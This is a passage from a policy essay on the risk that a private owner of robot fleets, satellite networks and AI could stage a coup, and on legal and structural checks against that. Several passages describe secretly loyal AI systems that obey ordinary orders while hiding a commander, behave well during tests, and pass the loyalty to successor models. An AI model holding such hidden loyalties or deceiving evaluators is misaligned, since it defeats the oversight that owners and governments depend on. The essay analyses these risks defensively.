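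An owner who wants lasting influence has reason to avoid shutting down the network, because each shutdown gives customers another reason to build an alternative. This matters less to someone attempting a coup, who might need the network down for only a few hours. The only substitutes useful against him are those already in place, such as old radios that the troops still know how to use.

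## Whether employees, courts and armed forces would stop the owner

Musk's staff reportedly carried out the Kherson shutdown, which weakens the case that employees, judges or soldiers would stop the owner of a robot fleet. But withholding a service takes far fewer people than using force. Research on coups explains how plotters gain and lose the help they need.

### Why soldiers back the likely winner

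Naunihal Singh, the political scientist whose book Davidson relies on, catalogued every coup attempt he could identify between 1950 and 2000. According to Lawfare, most countries had at least one, including 80 per cent of those in sub-Saharan Africa. Singh also interviewed Ghanaian officers who had joined or opposed coups. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of them said their own politics had little to do with their choice. They backed the side they expected to win, out of self-interest and because they felt responsible for their soldiers.

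Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, whereas some earlier writers treated it as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, and others as a kind of election among officers. In a coordination game, each player's best move depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose a commander gains 1 if he resists a coup along with most of the army, loses 4 if he resists and most of the army doesn't, and gets 0 if he stays in barracks. If he puts the chance that most others will resist at p, his expected payoff from resisting is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Plotters who lower his estimate from 0.9 to 0.7 can therefore keep him in barracks without changing his opinion of the government.

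On the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes how coup plotters can make support look unanimous without capturing a radio station. They call the senior commanders together, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

Plotters can also lose a coup by misjudging their own side. In August 1991 the Soviet coup leaders had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his camp convinced the country that soldiers were deserting the plotters. Orbach writes that the plotters became almost certain their troops would disobey, so they cancelled the attack on parliament at the last moment. They would not have had that reason to cancel if they had commanded robots they knew would obey.

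Therefore, if the owner's forces are robots with a fixed allegiance, only the state's soldiers have to guess what other soldiers will do. If the state has robots too, the outcome also depends on what they do by default. Davidson thinks that a plotter could succeed with 10 per cent of an automated army if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Making military robots stand still when orders conflict would help whoever moved first, even though a designer might think it the safest default.

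Soldiers would also have fewer scruples about fighting a company's machines. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* says that coups are rarely bloody because officers don't want to fire on fellow soldiers or sacrifice their own troops to a lost cause. An officer who would never shoot at another regiment might readily destroy a robot, though he would still worry about his own troops. But robots could fight for as long as their owner wanted, whereas human plotters usually surrender or flee when they start losing.

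Singh may underrate legitimacy. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and offers counterexamples from elsewhere. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and undecided officers had begun to lean toward supporting them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. In Turkey in 2016 the rebels seized a television station and broadcast from it, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

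These cases support the expectation that the state would win, since a private owner would have much less legitimacy than a general. But the emperor and the Turkish crowds succeeded because the rebels were people. An emperor's order would have no effect on a robot unless someone had designed the robot to obey it, and a robot tank would have no crew who might refuse to drive into a crowd.

### The people a robot company still needs

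If a robot company's remaining staff and suppliers refused to help, the effect would depend on how soon the fleet felt it.

| People | When their refusal would take effect | What could replace them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators who drive or supervise robots | Within minutes | Robots that act on their own |
| Site staff and customers | As soon as they unplug chargers or press stop buttons | Unstaffed sites that the owner controls |
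| Technicians | Within days | Robots that repair robots |
| Engineers who write updates | At the next update | AI that writes and tests software |
| Suppliers of parts | When stocks run out, perhaps after months | Larger stocks or the owner's own factories |

Ukraine's machine-gun robot could have guarded its position for only about two days without someone reloading it, so technicians are a strong check on the owner for now. Parts suppliers are a weaker check, because a short operation could be over before they noticed. Operators could stop a fleet fastest, but every improvement in autonomy means fewer of them are needed, and companies will make those improvements to save on wages.

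A smaller staff also makes an illegal plan easier to keep secret. Suppose that each person who knows about the plan has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If a thousand people know, someone will almost certainly report it. The chance that nobody does is 37 per cent if a hundred people know and 90 per cent if ten do. Real colleagues influence one another, so one resignation may lead to fifty, or a loyal group may keep everybody quiet. Employees probably can't be relied on to stop the owner once the owner needs only a few dozen of them.

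Employees may also side with the boss. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The employees used their power over the company to overrule the directors who were supposed to supervise him. Many employees of technology firms own shares, which gives them another reason to want the owner to succeed.

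Forethought describes how a company could lose its internal objectors without anyone intending it. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want it to follow ethical rules as well, but managers say that would slow the work down. The system will then do legal things that a conscientious engineer might refuse to do. Forethought gives the example of building a secret loyalty into the next AI system, which would be harmful but might be legal.

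### When the formal commander isn't the real one

A secret loyalty matters most when the owner isn't supposed to be in charge. He doesn't need one while the robots openly take his orders, but he might want one in robots he sells to an army, or in his own fleet in case he loses control of the company.

Suppose shareholders dismiss the owner and a court gives his successor the passwords. If the robots are secretly loyal to the former owner, they will still obey the successor's ordinary orders for months, because disobeying would expose that loyalty. Requiring two officials to approve every command wouldn't help either, because the robots could act on someone else's order even if both officials refused. These checks regulate who may give orders, so they work only if the robots have no hidden commander.

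Secretly loyal AI systems are not close at hand. Forethought said in 2025 that researchers had trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. It also said that a company would find it very hard to add a secret loyalty to a major model without anyone noticing, because this took so much technical work. The engineers who do that work are therefore a safeguard for now. The danger grows if AI takes over from them, since a secretly loyal system could help build its successors and pass the loyalty on.

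Behavioural tests might miss a hidden purpose in a system, because the system would have reason to behave well during tests. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding it if they could examine the training data and the inside of the model.

### The East India Company

The best-known private army in history belonged to the English East India Company, which had a government's permission to keep it. The company received a royal charter in 1600 to trade in Asia. Its army had fewer than 20,000 soldiers in the early 1760s. Estimates for the first years of the nineteenth century range from about 150,000 to 260,000, and the highest would make it about twice the size of Britain's own army.

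Taxes paid for most of this growth. In 1765, after the company won a series of battles in Bengal, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect land revenue there. Each new territory brought in more revenue, which could pay for more soldiers, most of them Indian. The company also borrowed heavily and was close to bankruptcy by 1772.

The British Parliament first gained real power over the East India Company because the company needed a loan. Parliament took another 85 years to remove the army from the company's control.

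| Year | What Parliament did |
| --- | --- |
| 1773 | Lent the company money, created a governor-general, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence on military and revenue matters |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control through which ministers could direct the company's civil, military and revenue affairs |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trading business and left it to govern India on behalf of the Crown |
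| 1853 | Renewed its powers without a fixed term and let the Crown appoint some of its directors |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown |

The East India Company resisted, and in 1783 it helped to defeat a stronger bill with the support of King George III, who then dismissed the ministers who had proposed the bill. Parliament ended the company's rule in India only after most of the company's Bengal army had rebelled in 1857.

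The company's history shows that a firm can build an army on the scale of a state's while its home government knows and largely approves. It also shows that a legislature can bring such a firm under control without fighting it, provided the firm needs a charter, credit or trading rights. But Parliament had plenty of time because the army was months away by sea and never threatened London, whereas a robot fleet based in Texas would be inside the country whose government had to restrain it.

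The comparison also fails because the company's soldiers could refuse to serve. Indian soldiers mutinied against the company in 1857. When the Crown took over, thousands of the company's European soldiers protested at being transferred without their consent, and about 10,000 chose to leave. An owner of robots would not face mutiny or protest from them, and neither would a government that took them from him.

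### Wagner's mutiny

The Russian mercenary company Wagner rebelled against its own state on 23 June 2023. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, claimed to have 25,000 fighters, though British intelligence reportedly put the figure at about 8,000. They occupied the headquarters of Russia's southern military command in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance. A column then drove towards Moscow and, by Prigozhin's account, came within 200 kilometres of it in a day. Wagner fighters shot down several military aircraft on the way, killing people on board.

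Wagner was private mainly in name. President Putin said after the mutiny that the state had paid it about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Its tanks and shells came from the army, and Prigozhin had publicly accused the defence ministry for months of withholding ammunition. The ministry had also ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. The state's control over Wagner's supplies and legal status gave Prigozhin a reason to act quickly.

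Prigozhin turned back on 24 June after President Lukashenko of Belarus negotiated a deal under which Russia would drop the charges against him and let him leave for Belarus. Prigozhin said he wanted to avoid bloodshed. He may also have concluded that he couldn't win, since no large part of the army had joined him and Putin had denounced the mutiny on television as treason. He died in a plane crash two months later.

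Singh's theory explains this case fairly well. Most Russian units seem to have neither joined Wagner nor fought it, presumably because commanders were waiting to see what others would do. Their hesitation let a few thousand people cross a large part of the country, but Prigozhin needed active support to hold Moscow and didn't get it. This is worrying for any country that relies on its army to stop a private force immediately.

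A robot owner would start without several of Wagner's advantages. Wagner's fighters had combat experience and heavy weapons from the state, and Russian soldiers had fought on the same side. But robots have no families to threaten, and the state could offer an amnesty to their owner but not to them. If a single person commands the whole force, one deal or one arrest may end the mutiny, unless he has left standing orders that the robots carry out without him.

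### Whether American law covers a robot fleet

In 1879 Herman Presser rode through Chicago on horseback with a cavalry sword, leading about 400 men with rifles. They belonged to a workers' society that trained its members in military exercises. Illinois fined him $10 under a law that barred "any body of men whatever", apart from the official militia and federal troops, from forming a military company or parading with arms without the governor's permission. He appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886).

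All 50 states now prohibit private militias through their constitutions, their statutes or both. In *Expert Statement*, written for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, McCord (2022) counts 29 states with a law like the one in Illinois. Twenty-five states have laws that generally bar people from teaching or practising the use of weapons or other harmful techniques to further a civil disorder. Eleven states prohibit people from falsely taking on the work of police or other officials. McCord adds that the Second Amendment right to bear arms doesn't protect private armies, as the Supreme Court repeated in 2008.

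State laws against unsanctioned militias are a poor match for robots. CNAS's *Modernize States' Legislative Efforts on Unsanctioned Militias While Protecting Constitutional Rights* (2026) finds that the prohibitions generally depend on a combination of firearms, training and at least two people. A robot fleet might have no firearms, and loading software into a robot isn't obviously training anybody. A prosecutor might argue that 1,500 people who supervised armed robots were a "body of men". That wording would be harder to apply to one owner with a fully automated force, although he would be more dangerous. Federal law has a similar gap because seditious conspiracy requires at least two people, although one person can commit the separate crime of rebellion.

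New Mexico's approach is more promising. According to CNAS, the state can ask a court to stop paramilitary activity because it usurps the governor's authority over military power. That argument could cover robots, since it concerns what a force does and under whose authority. A judge would still have to decide that the fleet was a military force, which would be difficult while the robots were doing ordinary warehouse work.

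Weapons law applies to a company only if it arms its machines. US federal law bans civilians from owning machine guns made after 1986, requires registration of grenades, bombs and similar devices, and requires a licence to make explosives. Aviation law forbids anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the regulator has authorised it. No comparable general federal law bans mounting an ordinary semi-automatic rifle on a ground robot.

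A Massachusetts bill, described in Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots. It would also forbid using any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. The state's House of Representatives approved it, according to Franklin Observer's *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill*. The ban on restraint matters more for an unarmed fleet, because a humanoid robot could hold someone against a wall without a weapon. The bill would exempt the US military, the state's National Guard and some defence contractors, so a robot maker with a qualifying federal contract could lawfully build armed robots.

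For an unarmed fleet, the law therefore depends mostly on what the robots do. A company can legally own a million of them. If they trap people in a building or block a motorway, ordinary laws against false imprisonment and obstruction apply, but those laws allow punishment only after the fleet has acted. States have also been slow to enforce their militia laws against people who openly carry rifles. McCord attributes this partly to old statutes that officials barely know, uncertainty about what they would have to prove, and a lack of political will. Local officials would probably be even more reluctant to prosecute a county's largest employer.

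The government can use some emergency powers even if the owner hasn't broken any law. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president make companies put government orders first. Other laws let the president take over a factory that refuses a military order, in some cases only in wartime or when war is imminent. The Communications Act lets the president close private radio stations or put them under government control in a national emergency, with compensation for the owner.

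None of this amounts to a general right to seize a company. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. A president who seized a robot fleet because he feared what its owner might do could meet the same objection, although judges would probably be more sympathetic if the robots had already attacked someone.

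### What a government could do within days

If the government had evidence of a plot, it could act without a vote in Congress. Police with warrants could first arrest the owner and his senior managers, within hours, and officials could ask a judge to freeze the company's accounts. They could also tell customers to unplug the robots in their buildings. If the owner's machines were already preventing the authorities from enforcing the law, the president could send troops under the Insurrection Act after issuing a formal order to disperse.

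The government would most urgently need to occupy the site from which the company sends updates to its robots. Switching off the servers there would block new orders but leave the robots with their last ones. To tell the whole fleet to stop, the government would need the right digital keys and probably some engineers who knew the system. If AI had replaced those engineers, they could no longer obstruct the owner, and officials might find nobody able to help them take over from him.

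If the company were SpaceX, officials would also have to consider how much the government depends on it for launches and satellites. Soldiers could surround a launch site within hours, but the government couldn't launch the company's rockets without its crews. If the government arrested the owner and the staff walked out in protest, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do, it could lose those launches for months. Shutting down the satellite network to isolate the robots might also disconnect the troops sent to deal with them.

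The government would readily accept the harm caused by raiding a factory during an attack, but it would be more reluctant a month earlier. Suppose intelligence officials thought there was a one in ten chance that a factory was making weapons. A raid would most likely find an ordinary factory, and the government would have damaged a major supplier, invited a lawsuit and probably hurt the stock market. An official might reasonably ask for another week of surveillance, and an ally of the owner in the White House could delay the raid by repeating that request.

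The government could learn more by sending inspectors before soldiers. If the owner let them in, they would see whether he had drones, and a refusal would give a judge a better reason to issue a warrant. But if the company could secretly switch its factories to making weapons, the request to inspect would also warn the owner that he had little time left.

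## Controls on energy, computing and communications

A government that discovers a plot may have only days to act, so the outcome depends heavily on what the owner already controls. Rules on energy, computing and communications could limit that control in advance without regulating the robots.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives a reason to expect control over some of these inputs to concentrate. It describes robots as the product of stacked layers: compute, models, hardware, the firms that fit robots into a workplace, and the channels that sell them. Liu writes that "control can accumulate upstream even when downstream deployment remains fragmented." For example, a thousand warehouses could each choose their own robots while two or three companies supplied the models for all of them.

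Liu's evidence comes from studies of cloud computing and AI models, where newcomers face high barriers and customers find it hard to switch. He accepts that robots with general-purpose AI are still mostly in research, trials or early sales, so the tendency is a prediction. Ukraine has 270 makers of ground robots, but that doesn't refute the prediction, because they could all end up using the same coordinating software. Liu is concerned with jobs and market power, not coups. His layers also leave out electricity and communications, and an owner who controlled these too would depend even less on others.

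### Keeping robots, networks and power supply apart

Structural separation would bar anyone who controls a large robot fleet from also controlling a communications network or a major supplier of electricity or computing. A fleet owner would have to buy those services from companies that could refuse to sell them. Congress imposed a similar rule in 1934, barring companies that carried airmail from sharing an owner with aircraft makers. A holding company that owned both Boeing and United Air Lines then split into three companies.

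No such law covers robots. The closest equivalent is merger review, which applies only when companies combine. In the United States, the parties to a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, then usually wait 30 days. The agency reviewing the merger can demand more documents, which often adds months, but it must persuade a court to block the deal. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, the court asks whether the merger may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

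The test doesn't cover physical power as such. Bill Rinner, a Justice Department antitrust official, described his division in a June 2025 speech as "a law enforcer protecting free markets, not as a regulator" (*DAAG Bill Rinner Delivers Remarks to the George Washington University*).

A vertical merger, between a company and its supplier, can still fail the test if the merged company could deny its competitors something they need. Suppose SpaceX bought Tesla and then refused to connect other makers' robots to Starlink. If those makers could rent connections from telephone companies at a similar price, competition would barely suffer and a court would probably allow the deal, even though it would leave one owner with the robots, the network, the batteries and the data centres.

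Courts also have little recent guidance on vertical mergers. The Supreme Court's last decision on a merger between companies that weren't direct competitors was in 1972, as the Justice Department's David Lawrence pointed out in *Director David Lawrence Delivers Remarks at the New York State Bar Association*. The Court made Ford sell a spark-plug business. Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, cites a former department official who thinks a Tesla-SpaceX deal faces a real antitrust risk, even though regulators tend to think vertical mergers help competition by making supply chains more efficient.

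Some public bodies can consider more than competition. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for example, must decide whether a transfer of radio licences serves the public interest. But this test applies only if control of the licences changes hands, and Musk already has more than 82 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tesla board chair says no merger deal yet with SpaceX*. If SpaceX bought Tesla and he kept his majority, there might be no transfer to review. British law offers a better model. Ministers there can intervene in a media merger to stop one owner from gaining too much influence over public debate, and Parliament could add physical power to the grounds for intervention. Ministers could abuse that discretion, as the American government abused its own when it retaliated against Anthropic.

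The reported obstacles to the Tesla-SpaceX merger are mostly political. According to The Standard's *Musk's political baggage clouds prospects for SpaceX-Tesla deal* (2026), antitrust experts expect few competition problems in the United States because the companies sell in largely separate markets. SpaceX's defence contracts are a bigger problem because a merger would put a major Pentagon supplier and Tesla's Shanghai factory under one company, giving Beijing a way to put pressure on SpaceX. Analysts doubt that this would stop the deal.

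Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects the companies to promise limits on the links between them. He doesn't think the Trump administration would enforce those limits, but in 2029 a new administration could try to undo the merger. By then the companies might have shared staff, software and factories for two years, and separating them would be much harder than keeping them apart now.

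Other authorities could intervene. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX and Tesla Close In on Merger to Consolidate Musk's Empire* mentions the European Union, China and state attorneys general, including the one in Texas, where both companies are based. South Korea might worry about its carmakers. The Standard cites law professor Ioannis Kokkoris, who said regulators could make the merged company license key technologies to competitors. That might produce more robot makers, which would help if the danger is one firm getting far ahead, but it would leave Musk's fleet and network intact. Business Today's *Why China could be the biggest obstacle* contains a more far-reaching suggestion, that Tesla could hand majority control of its Chinese business to local investors and collect royalties. If the new owners also took over the software updates, Musk's fleet would no longer include the Teslas on Chinese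 roads.

Musk would still run both SpaceX and Tesla if their merger were blocked. DT Next's *Musk likely to merge SpaceX and Tesla into $4 trillion tech conglomerate* describes how the companies have long shared executives and are developing multibillion-dollar projects together. Shareholders who object will find it hard to sue, because Texas law requires them to hold at least 3 per cent of the stock, about $45 billion at Tesla.

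A separation rule would therefore have to cover common control as well as mergers. American banking law already does this. It treats anyone with 25 per cent of a bank's votes as controlling it, and lets the regulator decide that a smaller owner with a controlling influence does too. Musk owns about 20 per cent of Tesla, so a robot law that used only the 25 per cent test would not treat him as controlling the company.

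The rule would make companies somewhat less efficient, although they could still buy batteries and computing from each other. More seriously, it would apply to owners nobody has accused of building an army. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, most of them low wheeled machines that carry shelves. It also owns the largest cloud-computing business and is launching its own satellite internet service. Congress would have to break up Amazon or write an exemption, which every other owner would then ask for too.

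### A duty to keep serving customers

Telephone companies and electricity suppliers have long had to serve anyone who pays. American telephone companies also need the FCC's permission to discontinue a service. These rules don't currently cover satellite internet. When reporters asked Rubio about Ukraine's lost connections in October 2026, he said "a private commercial contract" governed how Ukraine could use the service and at what speed, according to The Straits Times' *Starlink access in Ukraine a decision for Musk, not White House*.

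A group of members of Congress objected in a letter to Hegseth, quoted in Fakti.bg's *New battle in Washington over Starlink*, arguing that a private provider alone shouldn't decide on coverage and availability when Ukraine's defence depends on them. They asked the Pentagon to assess whether it could use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which covers priority orders. The act counts military assistance to foreign countries as national defence, so it could probably cover Ukraine's connection. President Trump used the act for munitions in June 2026, but CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that he relied on a different part, which permits voluntary agreements between companies and the government.

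Title I would restrain Musk only if the president wanted it to. If the White House ordered the October limits, as Reuters reported, it would have been unlikely to use the act to reverse them. Congress could instead create a duty that applied whatever the president preferred. However, a 2022 Senate bill, described in Law360's *Satellites Could Beam Data To War Zones Under Senate Bill*, would have let the Pentagon buy satellite service for allies in a war but forbidden it to compel any company to provide the service.

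Musk has a serious argument against a duty to provide service. He wrote that customers may use Starlink only for civilian or defensive purposes because offensive military action would be "inappropriate for a commercial company" (Lynn, 2026, *Rep. Levin Says "an Unelected Billionaire" Shouldn't Control U.S. Foreign Policy*). If a company had to carry the signals for an attack, the enemy might treat its satellites as military targets. A duty would also need a price limit, since SpaceX could otherwise comply by offering every Ukrainian unit a connection at $25,000 a month.

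A duty to serve everyone equally would also have stopped SpaceX from cutting off Russian troops in February 2026. The law would need exceptions, and whoever decided on them would hold much of the power that Musk has now.

The problem is worse for robot fleets, because a utility or cloud provider that can refuse a customer is one of the checks on an owner who appears to be building an army. If the law required suppliers to serve him, he would be safe from refusal without owning a power station or a data centre. Any such duty should let suppliers stop serving a customer when a court has found good reason to suspect him of building an army.

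A narrower rule would avoid most of these objections. It could require a network owner to give a military customer, say, 48 hours' notice of any new limit, and to record who ordered it and why. Ukraine could then have kept its drones on the ground in October, and Congress would have known whom to question. Instead, Senator Richard Blumenthal had to ask the Pentagon who took part in the decision and when SpaceX may limit or end the service, according to Fakti.bg. The Pentagon could put a notice clause into its next contract without waiting for a law.

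Notice periods and service duties restrain owners who intend to obey the law. An owner who cut off service to an army in order to seize power would not give two days' notice.

### Second suppliers for the state

Customers rely less on a supplier's promises when they have another supplier. The European Union is building IRIS², a constellation of about 290 satellites for governments and businesses. When the European Commission signed the contract in December 2024, it put the cost at about €10.6 billion and planned full service for around 2030. A European consortium will run the system under terms set by the EU. European armies could then still communicate if they lost Starlink, but they would depend on the consortium and on EU politics instead.

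In the related field of military satellite launches, American law already requires a second source by making it government policy to keep at least two families of rockets available. In November 2026 the Space Force shared up to $985 million in launch work among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin, according to Defense Daily's *$985 Million For Launches Awarded By Space Force*.

Military satellite networks are less diverse. The Space Force gave SpaceX $4.16 billion for satellites that track moving aircraft and $2.29 billion for a network that carries military data. The Senate Appropriations Committee thinks these awards lacked meaningful competition. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the committee wants several companies to share the additional money for both programmes. Section 8127 of the committee's draft spending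 bill would limit non-competitive awards, but the chair hadn't said when the committee would debate the draft.

The cost of backup capacity falls as more suppliers share the work. To keep full service after losing any one supplier, a government with two needs each one to be able to carry the whole load, so it pays for 200 per cent of the capacity it uses. With three suppliers it needs 150 per cent, and with five it needs 125 per cent. These figures assume soldiers can switch networks easily. A Starlink dish connects only to Starlink, so each unit would need a second dish and some practice with it.

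The obvious objection is that the alternatives to SpaceX and Starlink are worse. In mid-November 2026 a United Launch Alliance rocket failed and destroyed 40 of Amazon's internet satellites. The accident, United Launch Alliance's first complete launch failure in nearly 20 years, set back both a competitor to SpaceX's rockets and a competitor to Starlink. Defense Daily's *Recovery of Starship Upper Stage on Nov. 14 Portends More Problems* reports that SpaceX recovered the upper stage of its new Starship rocket in the same week.

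A second supplier can also depend on the first. OneWeb and Amazon have both bought launches from SpaceX, so SpaceX's owner might still be able to delay their next satellites after losing a customer to them. Buying a second supplier's worse product for years is hard to defend to a budget committee, but a state that waits until it needs a second network will go without one for most of a decade.

### Remote access to batteries and inverters

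Lithuania has tried to stop manufacturers from being able to switch off energy equipment remotely. In November 2024 it passed a law that blocks Chinese manufacturers from remotely accessing solar, wind and storage sites of more than 100 kilowatts. The law applied to new projects from May 2025, and existing sites had until June 2026 to comply. Grid operators can now disconnect existing sites that haven't complied, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026).

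The 100-kilowatt threshold leaves out most owners. Kurier Wileński's *Koniec boomu czy „przejście do maratonu"?* (2026) reports 166,000 electricity producers with a little over 2 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, an average of about 12 kilowatts each. The new limit for subsidised home systems is 7 kilowatts. If 150,000 of the producers had 7-kilowatt systems, their combined capacity would be about 1 gigawatt, roughly half the total, and the law wouldn't protect any of it.

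A sudden loss of 1 gigawatt is still within what grid operators in continental Europe plan for. Small systems become dangerous mainly when one manufacturer can switch them off in many countries at once, so lowering the threshold in Lithuania alone wouldn't help much, and the EU would have to do it.

Under the law, a site depends on whoever maintains the system locally instead of on the manufacturer. Owners have to pay for this maintenance, and security fixes may arrive later because the manufacturer can no longer install them overnight. A less costly design would let data leave the site but block incoming commands unless the owner approved them. The manufacturer could then still see that a battery was overheating, but would have to contact someone to turn it off.

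Lithuania's law would not restrict a private owner like Musk, because it concerns Chinese companies. An American battery maker could keep full remote access to one site while a Chinese maker lost access to the site next door. A law meant to limit private power would have to apply to every manufacturer that can control more than, say, a gigawatt of other people's equipment on one grid, wherever the manufacturer is based. Even that law would not affect batteries the owner kept for his own robots, because he would be both the manufacturer and the site operator.

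### What a register of data centres would reveal

Governments could also require owners of large data centres to report them or obtain a licence. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 made companies report the location and total computing power of clusters above a certain size, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use, but neither rule required owners to report what the computers were doing.

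Such a register would be a poor way to find the system that commands a fleet. If one accelerator served ten robots, the remote computing for 10,000 robots would use about a thousandth of Colossus 2's capacity, so an inspector could not tell from the data centre's size whether it was running them. A million robots would need only about a tenth of its capacity. If the models ran on board the robots, there might be no command system in a data centre to find.

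Robot companies also leave other traces. Pahl, writing for the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, finds that none of the major commercial robot makers offers processing entirely on the device as a default. Their machines therefore send data elsewhere by default, and the port or refinery using them usually can't tell which cloud company processes it or in which country. Three American companies hold about two thirds of the world's cloud market, and US authorities can demand records from them. Investigators can go to the cloud company without alerting a fleet owner who rents servers, but they have to ask the owner himself if he owns the data centre, as SpaceX does.

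Reports from the workplaces would reveal more than reports from the data centres. Liu proposes that large users and suppliers regularly report each robot system's location, operating hours, model version, provider and integrator. A regulator could add these up and see that one company's software ran the robots at 8,000 sites. As an illustration, he suggests further review when one platform controls more than half the automated work in a regional market. Companies could manipulate the figures, so he wants outside auditors to check them.

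Data-centre reporting is better suited to detecting when one company is getting far ahead in AI, a condition on which Forethought's coup scenarios depend. A register would show if a company suddenly acquired several times as much computing as its competitors. It would cost owners little, but it would also give an attacker a list of targets. A licence would cost more, and an official could withhold it.

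### Who may disconnect a site

Grid operators already cut off customers in an emergency. A 2025 Texas law requires new users that draw 75 megawatts or more to be ready for disconnection during a power shortage. The technical means of disconnecting a very large data centre will therefore exist in some places anyway. The legal authority to do so is narrower, because an electricity shortage is easy to verify, unlike a suspected coup.

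Grid operators should not have to decide whether a customer is plotting against the state, and a single minister could abuse the power to disconnect sites as easily as a master switch for robots. The order should therefore normally come from a judge who has seen the evidence. Judges can act within hours if necessary, as they do with search warrants. In the rare cases when even that is too slow, the law could let a senior official publicly order a named site disconnected for 24 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a judge renewed it.

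Cutting off grid power works well against computing but badly against robots, because a very large data centre drains its batteries within hours, while a warehouse with one Megapack battery could keep its robots running for days. Neighbouring offices on the same line might lose power immediately. Sites with their own generators would keep running, so a disconnection order would also have to cover their gas supply. xAI, for example, installed gas turbines for its Memphis data centres to avoid waiting for grid power.

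Cutting a site's internet cable stops new orders faster than cutting its electricity stops the robots. But if the owner has his own satellites, the government would need his staff, or its own people in the control room, to disconnect the fleet from his network.

### Which measures work before a crisis

The table starts with the measures that do their work before a crisis and ends with the one that works only during it.

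| Measure | Before a crisis | Once a crisis has begun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural separation | Stops one owner from combining the parts | Too slow to start, but outside suppliers can still refuse |
| Reporting of data centres | Can reveal a lead in AI | Helps officials find sites, and little else |
| Second suppliers | Must exist years ahead | Keep the state connected if troops have the equipment |
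| Limits on remote access | Must be in place at each site | Block the manufacturer's commands automatically |
| Duties to serve | Restrain an owner who obeys the law | A plotter can ignore them |
| Disconnection | Deters slightly | Stops data centres quickly and robots slowly |

Second suppliers and limits on remote access rank in the middle of this ranking but are probably the best places to start. They have to be set up in advance, but then they protect the state without anyone having to judge the owner's intentions correctly in the first hours. Structural separation would prevent more, but a legislature would have to act against some of the country's largest companies before they had done anything wrong.

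## Licences, limits and checks for robot fleets

Robot makers already must follow quite a few rules, but governments wrote most of them to prevent accidents or keep out foreign technology. An American company could obey all of them and still have a million robots that only it could update.

### The American rule on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. New models on the list can't get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them. The agencies had warned that hostile parties could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to spy on Americans. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reports that somebody had gained access to as many as 7,000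 foreign-made robots in American homes.

The FCC's action is narrower than a ban on foreign robots. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can go on selling models the agency authorised earlier, people can keep the robots they have, and the action doesn't affect federal agencies. The Department of War can also exempt a robot or a whole class of robots.

The definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have sensors, a network connection and navigation software, so it includes robot vacuums as well as humanoids. It leaves out drones, fixed factory arms and connected cars, including Tesla's. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, a robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and more than 65 per cent of its component costs are domestic, rising to 75 per cent in 2029. The maker's nationality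 doesn't matter. An Optimus assembled in Fremont could count as foreign if too much of its component cost went to Tesla's Chinese suppliers. But if Tesla bought enough parts in the United States, the rule would not limit how many robots it could build there or update.

The listing would also have stopped software updates to foreign robots already in use, so the FCC suspended that effect on the same day. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows such updates until at least 1 January 2029, mainly so that makers can fix security holes and keep the robots working. Foreign makers therefore keep a channel that could be used to commandeer the robots. The episode also shows that American equipment rules can already restrict remote updates, and Congress could use the same system to put conditions on a domestic maker's updates.

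### Safety in Europe and identity codes in China

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machinery. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says the regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers companies that build machines for their own use, so an owner who built robots but never sold them would still have to comply. It doesn't cover weapons, road vehicles or machines specially designed for armies and police forces.

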